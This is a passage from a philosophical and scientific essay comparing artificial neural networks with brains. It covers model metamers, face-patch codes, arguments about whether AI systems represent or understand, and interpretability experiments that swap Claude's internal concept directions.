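A system's representation also depends on which differences it ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created stimuli that a network treats as nearly identical, called model metamers, and tested whether people could recognise them. For pictures, the procedure was:

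1. Give the network a photograph and record the activations at one stage.
2. Start with random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces almost the same activations at that stage.
3. Check that the network puts the new picture in the same category as the photograph.
4. Ask people which of 16 categories the new picture belongs to.

In a network that passes signals only forwards, later stages cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has discarded. If the network discards only the differences that people ignore when they recognise objects, people should put the metamer in the same category as the photograph.

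People often could not recognise the metamers. They performed close to chance on those from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, and many of the pictures looked like noise. The same happened with two networks trained to recognise spoken words. People also had trouble recognising metamers from networks trained without labels and from networks trained to rely less on texture. Training against adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still found them harder than natural pictures.

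Three of the networks ranked in the top four on a benchmark of how well networks predict the activity of neurons. This is consistent with the metamer results, because the benchmark tests networks only on the ways its own pictures differ from each other. A metamer differs from a photograph in ways the network ignores, and ordinary photographs may vary little in those ways.

The failures were also largely specific to each network. When people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. This is evidence against the claim that current networks have already converged. It also fits poorly with the Umwelt hypothesis, because differences found in only one network look more like errors than adaptations. Together, the metamers and the results of Qian and colleagues suggest that some differences from brains are shared by a group of networks, while others are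 specific to one.

One objection is that nobody encounters such pictures outside a laboratory. Face cells also fire strongly to synthetic pictures that people don't find face-like, so a picture matched to a few hundred face cells might look strange too. But that would only show that those cells are a small part of the visual system, whereas Feather and colleagues matched a complete stage of each network, which left the network no other way to distinguish the two pictures.

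### The face code as a test

Face cells allow a more detailed comparison. Features from AlexNet predict their firing well. Shi and colleagues describe AlexNet's performance on inferotemporal cells as typical of a large class of feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. But a network and a face patch would have to match in more than their features to share a code.

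| Property | What would have to match | What is known for face patches and feedforward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which differences between pictures change the activity | A good match for many pictures |
| Geometry | Which pictures produce similar activity, and how similar | The patch's arrangement of faces changes during the response, while each layer has one arrangement |
| Timing | How the code changes after a picture appears | The patch switches codes after about 100 milliseconds, but a unit produces one activation per picture |
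| Use | What later stages read out, and what the system does with it | Researchers can trace this in a network, but not yet in the monkey |

A high prediction score can hide the mismatch in timing. Researchers can fit one set of weights to a cell's early firing and another to its later firing, and AlexNet's features may predict both. But the change from one set of weights to the other comes from the researchers, not from anything in AlexNet.

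The face code switches within the same cells, while a feedforward network would need different units for the two codes. The order of processing could still be similar if we treat the network's layers as moments in time. Raugel and colleagues found that the first layers of DINOv3 best matched early MEG responses and that later layers best matched later ones. An early layer might likewise resemble the early face code, and a later layer the code after the switch.

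The mismatch is a limitation of feedforward networks, not of all artificial networks. The simulated network in which neighbouring units suppress one another reproduced the reversal. A better test of convergence is whether a network trained on a demanding visual task would develop such a switch without being designed to, because the Platonic hypothesis is about what systems learn.

### What could make two systems alike

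When a network's representations match a brain's, there are at least three possible reasons. Both may have learned from inputs with the same statistics, such as the edges and textures of everyday scenes. They may have had to solve the same tasks. Or they may work by the same mechanism, carrying out similar steps in a similar order. Only the third reason would justify using the network to explain how the brain works.

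Raugel and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the input. They trained three copies of one network on 10 million pictures each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the copy trained on everyday photographs matched it best, even in V1. So the input matters, although a network can learn some of the same things from quite different pictures. The size of the advantage is uncertain. The volunteers saw only everyday scenes, so the other two copies may have done worse partly because the test pictures were unlike anything in their training.

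The evidence about tasks is mixed. Linsley and colleagues recount an early finding that a network trained to classify objects matched neural responses better than one trained to predict those responses directly. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the visual cortex. But networks trained without labels have since matched neural responses well too, so recognising named objects can't be the only task that leads to a match. As for mechanism, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* reports that some network designs resemble the visual cortex before training, and neither learned statistics nor a trained task can explain that part of the match.

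To separate the three explanations, researchers could train eight networks, one for each combination of two kinds of image, two tasks and two designs, one feedforward and one with suppression between neighbouring units. The networks would need to perform their tasks about equally well, and researchers would compare them with brains using both kinds of image. If changing the training images lowered the match whatever the task and design, shared input would be the main explanation. If changing the task lowered it whatever the images and design, the main explanation would be shared demands. If the match fell only when both the images and the task changed, that would mean either one can make up for the other.

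Studying a second species would help decide between the Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses. Bosch and colleagues want to know which networks resemble mice, which resemble people, and how much the two groups overlap. Researchers could train one series of networks on what a mouse sees and does and another on what a person sees and does, with each network in a series more capable than the last. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the two series will grow more alike as the networks become more capable, at least to the extent that their inputs share information. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that each series will match its own species best, however capable its networks become.

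Neither experiment would establish a shared mechanism, because different steps can produce similar activity. To test for one, researchers would have to interfere with the same step in both systems. If suppression between neighbours causes the switch in a face patch, as Shi and colleagues suspect, then weakening it should prevent the switch in both the monkey and the simulated network. If the switch disappeared only in the network, the two systems would be producing it by different means.

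## What brain findings can show about representation and understanding in AI

People often compare brains with AI systems to find out whether an AI system represents or understands what it processes. Three arguments use brain research to answer this question. One starts from similarities between brain activity and AI activity, another from features that brains have and AI systems lack, and a third from how little anyone knows about what human neurons mean. Whether each argument works depends partly on what "understanding" means.

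### Four senses of "understanding"

Someone who asks whether a language model understands the word "spider" might have any of four things in mind:

- Competent use: whether the model uses the word correctly, including in questions that did not occur in its training.
- A model of the subject matter: whether the language model has internal states that correspond to spiders, webs and legs and to the relations between them, and uses these states to work out its answers.
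- Grasp of reference: whether the word, as the model uses it, is about real spiders and not just connected with other words.
- Conscious grasp: whether the model has any experience of understanding, like a person who suddenly sees the point of a joke.

A system could have some of these without the others. For example, a huge table of stored questions and answers could use the word "spider" competently without containing a model of spiders.

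Researchers can test competent use from behaviour alone. Findings about representation are most directly relevant to whether a system has a model of the subject matter, because they can show which internal states it uses. They are only partly relevant to reference, which may also depend on how the system acquired those states. They are relevant to conscious grasp only when combined with a theory of which internal states are conscious. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of some language models are about the world, but think this is probably not enough for understanding.

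### The argument from similarity

1. When people look at a face or read a sentence, their brain activity represents it and helps them to understand it.
2. An AI system's activity in response to the same face or sentence resembles the brain's.
3. If the activity of two systems is similar, it represents the same things.
4. If two systems represent the same things, they understand the same things.
5. So the AI system represents and understands what people do.

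The second premise is partly true. Artificial neural networks predict some brain activity well, but similarity scores can be high for irrelevant reasons and can miss important parts of a computation.

Systems that give the same answers may work differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six small networks by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each network that kept the same procedure, then tested whether a network's activity was more similar to that of its own variants than to that of another network. The score is 1 if similarity does not distinguish the two networks and 0 if it always does. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

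The method also worked on real language models. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, do this in different ways. Sun and Toneva's method gave an average score of 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Similarity can therefore be good evidence of a shared procedure, but this test needs variants of each system. The researchers made these by altering parts of the models that the task does not depend on, which nobody can do to a human brain.

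According to most theories of content, content depends on history or use. If so, the third premise is false. Similarity does support the weaker claim that the two systems carry much of the same information.

The fourth premise fails for most senses of understanding. A phone that unlocks when it detects its owner's face may represent the face, but few people would say it understands who the owner is. The premise is most plausible if understanding means having a model of the subject matter, and if "represent the same things" includes the relations between those things and how the system uses what it represents. In that case, an AI system's similarity to a brain is a reason to look for such a model in the system, where researchers can test for it directly.

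### The argument from missing features

1. Brains have a certain feature, such as feedback loops or a body.
2. An AI system lacks it.
3. Nothing can represent or understand a certain subject without that feature.
4. So the AI system does not represent or understand the subject.

Several candidates for the feature come from *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), in which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues discuss research into Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They note that Claude has no body to give it pleasure or pain, that a conversation does not change its connections, and that it largely lacks the loops that sustain activity in a brain without new input.

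It can be hard to tell whether an AI system lacks a feature. Signals in a language model pass through its layers in one direction, but the model's output becomes part of its next input, which forms a kind of loop. A network without loops can also do whatever a network with loops can do in a limited number of steps, if it has a layer for each step. The truth of the second premise therefore depends on whether the feature in question is the physical loop or what the loop does.

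The third premise is harder to defend. Brain research can show how people understand something, but not that there is no other way to understand it. After certain brain injuries, a person may form no new lasting memories of events but still understand a conversation, so understanding a conversation can't require forming such memories. There is also little reason to think that representation requires a code that switches, as the one in face patches does, because nobody has shown that even monkeys need the switch to recognise faces.

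The premise can also be true by definition. If grasping what "spider" refers to includes being able to recognise a spider by sight, a model that processes only text can't do it, and brain recordings add nothing to that conclusion. A theory that ties consciousness to living tissue would rule out conscious grasp in AI systems, but Dehaene and colleagues regard many details of how the brain is built as irrelevant to consciousness.

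### The argument from ignorance about neurons

1. Nobody can say exactly what the activity of most human neurons means.
2. People nevertheless understand many things.
3. So a system can understand things even if nobody can say what its internal states mean.
4. So ignorance about an AI system's internal states is no reason to deny that it understands.

The first premise is reasonable for neurons involved in abstract thought, but less so for neurons that respond to orientation or location. The second is about as secure as any claim about understanding. Long before anyone recorded from a neuron, people were sure that other people understood things, because of what others said and did and because others were much like themselves.

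If the first two premises are true, the third follows, because a single example shows that something is possible. The fourth also follows, provided that ignorance is the only reason given. It rebuts the argument that a model can't understand anything because its internal states are just numbers that nobody can interpret, since human firing rates are also numbers that nobody can fully interpret.

However, the argument doesn't show that any AI system does understand. Nobody can say what the pressure patterns in a storm mean, but that is no reason to think storms understand anything. Suppose researchers would be just as likely to fail to interpret a model's states if it understood as if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model understood should still think so after learning that researchers can't interpret its states.

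The argument also leaves other objections to AI understanding unanswered. A critic who points out that a model answers a question correctly but fails when it is reworded, or that the model relies on a shortcut, is appealing to what we know about the model rather than to our ignorance. The evidence that convinces us that people understand is also weaker for AI. A person who explains a joke well has probably understood it, but a model trained on millions of human explanations might explain one well without understanding it. Evidence about how the model produces its answers could help distinguish these possibilities.

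### What researchers can test in the AI system itself

Researchers with access to an artificial network can record every activation and change any of them precisely. They can therefore run the same input with and without a change, or hold one route from input to output fixed and see whether an effect disappears.

Even with complete access to a model, researchers have to find out which combinations of activations matter, and artificially changing activations can produce activity that never occurs normally. Outside researchers also can't examine the activations of many of the most capable models, because companies keep those models closed.

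To decide when such tests show that a language model represents something, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria. They apply to a pattern of activations, a property of the input, such as the language of a passage, and a task:

| Criterion | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a decoder to infer the property from them |
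| Use | The system uses that information to do the task | Remove the information and see whether performance falls |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Make them indicate a different value and see whether the system makes the matching mistake |

The first criterion alone is too weak, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also notes.

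*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which misrepresentation explains a mistake. A network receives two pairs of faces and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the expressions match in both pairs or in neither. Part of the network indicates whether the second pair matches. If this part indicates a match when only the first pair matches, the network will wrongly answer that the pairs are alike.

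*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes Harding's criteria. It objects that if a model represents something only relative to a task, claims about representation become less general and explain less. It also argues that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own, so it need not be a condition for having a representation.

### Units that respond to pictures and words

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described units in CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, that seemed to resemble human concept cells. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. The researchers called such units multimodal neurons.

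CLIP's training helps explain the resemblance. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this kind of training as teaching the network which pictures and captions belong together, so that pictures and text with related content end up close together in one space. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" often have similar captions. The unit's response therefore reflects which things occur together in the training data and doesn't show that CLIP has the abstract concept of a spider.

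| | Human concept cells | CLIP's multimodal units |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to pictures and a written name | Yes | Yes |
| Respond to more than one thing | Probably, though tests cover few things | Yes, often to several related things |
| Can acquire a new association quickly | Yes, soon after the patient learns it | No, the weights stay the same after training |
| Can researchers change their activity exactly? | No | Yes |

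When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This shows that written words can influence how CLIP classifies objects, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Its units may have misrepresented the apple as an iPod, or they may have correctly represented the word on the label, with the mistake coming later, when CLIP had to choose one description for the whole picture.

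*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) shows how much it matters to test whether a network uses its representations. The representations in the networks the paper tested met several criteria for concepts but failed those concerned with causes. In more recent experiments, changing the internal states of much larger models affected their answers.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

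Researchers at Anthropic ran the most extensive of these experiments, on several versions of Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a method they call the Jacobian lens to look for internal states that a model could put into words, even if it doesn't do so at the time.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer has a list of activations, *h*. The model multiplies the list in its final layer by a table of weights, *W*, to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens estimates how activations in an earlier layer would affect the scores:

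scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

*J* is a table of how much a small change in each activation of the earlier layer changes each activation of the final layer, for the current token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged *J* over 1,000 pieces of text. Suppose one pattern of activity raises the score of "lightning" by 2 in every text, and another raises it by 6 in only one. The averages are 2 and 0.006, so the lens links the first pattern to "lightning" and gives the second almost no weight.

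This gives each token a direction in the space of activations. Only about 25 are clearly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these directions can account for.

To test whether the model uses these states, they asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5, and left everything else the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

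On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, a swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6" directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the answer. If the animal swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

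Gurnee and colleagues also found a pattern for each hidden step without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over different questions that involve the same step. Only 10–15% of the variance in these patterns was in the J-space. The table shows what happened when they swapped each part in 90 questions.

| Part of the pattern swapped | Predicted answer produced |
|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
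| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Most of the effect of "everything else" therefore passed through the J-space. This is also a reason to be cautious about the argument from similarity. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, so a similarity score that depends mostly on variance could miss the part that matters most for this kind of reasoning.

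A model of the subject matter should also let a system use one internal state for many purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in Claude's internal state, Claude answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures may mean that the model represents small numbers in some other way, or that the lens didn't find the right directions.

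### Harding's criteria applied to a Spanish passage

One experiment lets us apply all three of Harding's criteria to the same state. Claude read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned the language. In different trials, it had to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

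| Criterion | Naming the language | Continuing the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Spanish" appears in the lens | "Spanish" appears about as often |
| Use | The swap changes the answer | The swap has almost no effect |
| Misrepresentation | Claude wrongly answers "French" | Claude still writes in Spanish |

The swap also changed Claude's answers to questions that depended on the language. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, and "franc" instead of "peseta" when asked for the currency before the euro. But it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish passage. Results were similar across eight passages.

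By Harding's criteria, this state represents the language when Claude has to name it or reason about it, but not when Claude continues the passage. Claude must be using information from elsewhere to keep writing in Spanish. The decoder's dictum would wrongly imply that the state represents the language in both cases, since the information is equally easy to find in both. The result also counts against the objection that representation shouldn't be relative to a task. Saying simply that Claude represents the language would be true, but it wouldn't show which state is responsible for which ability.

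One reason for caution is that the error was artificial, like the one produced by stimulating a face patch with an electrode. It would be more convincing to find passages whose language Claude misidentifies without interference and check whether the J-space contains the same mistake. A second reason is that the state might represent either the French language or France, because Victor Hugo, "bonjour" and the franc are associated with both. Giving Claude a passage in Canadian French and asking about its author's country could help distinguish the two.

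The lens also misses information that the model uses, so an empty readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information. For example, Claude has to track how many characters each line of text contains to break lines in the right place. While Claude continued a passage, no character count appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, "46" appeared in the J-space, and a swap changed the answer to "65".

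### What these findings say about understanding

The swaps are good evidence that Claude has a model of some subjects. Claude forms an internal state for the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. Replacing that state with one for a different animal changes the answer, so Claude isn't just associating "spins webs" with "8". The evidence covers short questions about familiar facts, so it doesn't show that Claude has an equally good model of every subject it can discuss.

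Other tests show which abilities depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its ten most active directions for each token across many layers, Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write out the working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

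The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. It lists active concepts but not how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whether the model represented a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. Some readouts make no sense to humans, and nobody knows what causes a piece of information to enter the J-space.

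Most of the evidence also comes from a company's study of its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, in a commentary Anthropic invited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Independent tests of the full set of experiments would be more persuasive.

The most disputed question is whether the findings are relevant to conscious understanding. According to global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does something similar, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and colleagues agree that there are many parallels, and ask for evidence that information enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter the brain's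 workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested Claude with mixtures of two country names. In early layers, activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From just over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to the pattern for one country or the other. This resembles the sudden change in the brain, but Dehaene and colleagues think it is unclear whether Claude's limits on how much it can hold at once are like those of people.

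These results are evidence of conscious grasp for those who accept the theory, but not for anyone who thinks consciousness requires something more, such as a living brain. In a separate commentary in the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but they remain very uncertain.

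Claude's descriptions of its own experience are poor evidence about whether it has any. Suppressing part of the J-space made these descriptions more detached and mechanical, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of how an imaginary person felt on opening a letter. The J-space therefore seems to support talk about experience in general.

### Whether a text-trained model refers to the world

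Even if a language model has a state for spiders that it uses correctly, a sceptic can ask what makes the state about spiders. Harnad described this problem in 1990 for earlier AI systems, which computed with symbols. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They call it the vector grounding problem.

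Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the sceptical case in 2020 with an imaginary octopus. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the speakers. It has never come across a coconut, so "coconut" seems to mean nothing in its messages, however sensible they look to the other speaker.

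Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
- Communicative grounding is what speakers achieve when they agree on what they mean.
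- Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of facts.

They argue that only the first solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another, even when one of them is a picture. They imagine a model that learns to predict recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. Its words would be richly connected to sights and movements, but like a language model, it would have only data that people had produced. On this view, CLIP's link between a photograph of a spider and the word "spider" isn't enough to make either of them about spiders.

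Nor is a similar structure enough. Given a few colour names with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, the language model GPT-3 could work out the amounts for other colours. Its states may therefore be arranged much as colours are, but similar structures are too easy to find for this to settle what the states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for reference has further steps:

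1. A state refers to something if it carries information about it and, through learning or selection, has acquired a function that involves it.
2. The text used to train language models carries information about the world, because the people who wrote it had been in contact with the world.
3. An indirect connection is enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it.
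4. Learning to predict the next token gives a model only a function that involves words.
5. Many models then receive further training in which people rate their answers, partly for truth. This gives the models the function of producing answers that match the world.
6. So some states of these models refer to things in the world.

A sceptic could object to the third step that people can use their experience of seeing and touching metals and rocks to make sense of what they read about uranium, while a text-trained model has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the model is one more link in the chain by which people pass on knowledge, and that each link doesn't need its own contact with the world.

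The fifth step seems weaker. The training makes the model more likely to give answers that raters approve of, even when those answers are plausible but false. Shea says that the frog represents flies because only flies help it survive. The same reasoning may count against reference here, because truth affects the training only through the raters' approval. Defenders could answer that companies choose and instruct the raters in order to get true answers, so truth still helps explain why the model works as it does.

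The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the fifth step. Even if a model has the function of giving true answers, this doesn't show which internal state refers to spiders. Experiments like the swap between "spider" and "ant" can help by identifying the state the model uses to answer questions about spiders. They can't establish the rest of the argument, because the state would affect the answers in the same way whether or not it referred to anything.

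Other philosophers describe language models' relation to the world differently. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if reference arises in these models, it is because human use of words leaves patterns in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have defined, rather than directly representing the world. In his view, people mostly use the models to generate invented examples of that text. He starts from how scientific models represent their subjects, so his conclusion is about a language model as a whole. It could be right even if some states inside the model referred to particular things.

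Brain research offers little help with the central disagreement, which is whether a system can refer to things if all its information about the world comes from people's words. Every person whose brain has been studied learned about the world through a body and at least some of the senses, as well as from other people's words. Even if a neuron responds to a concept that someone knows only from reading, researchers can't tell whether that response could have acquired its meaning without the person's earlier bodily and sensory experience.
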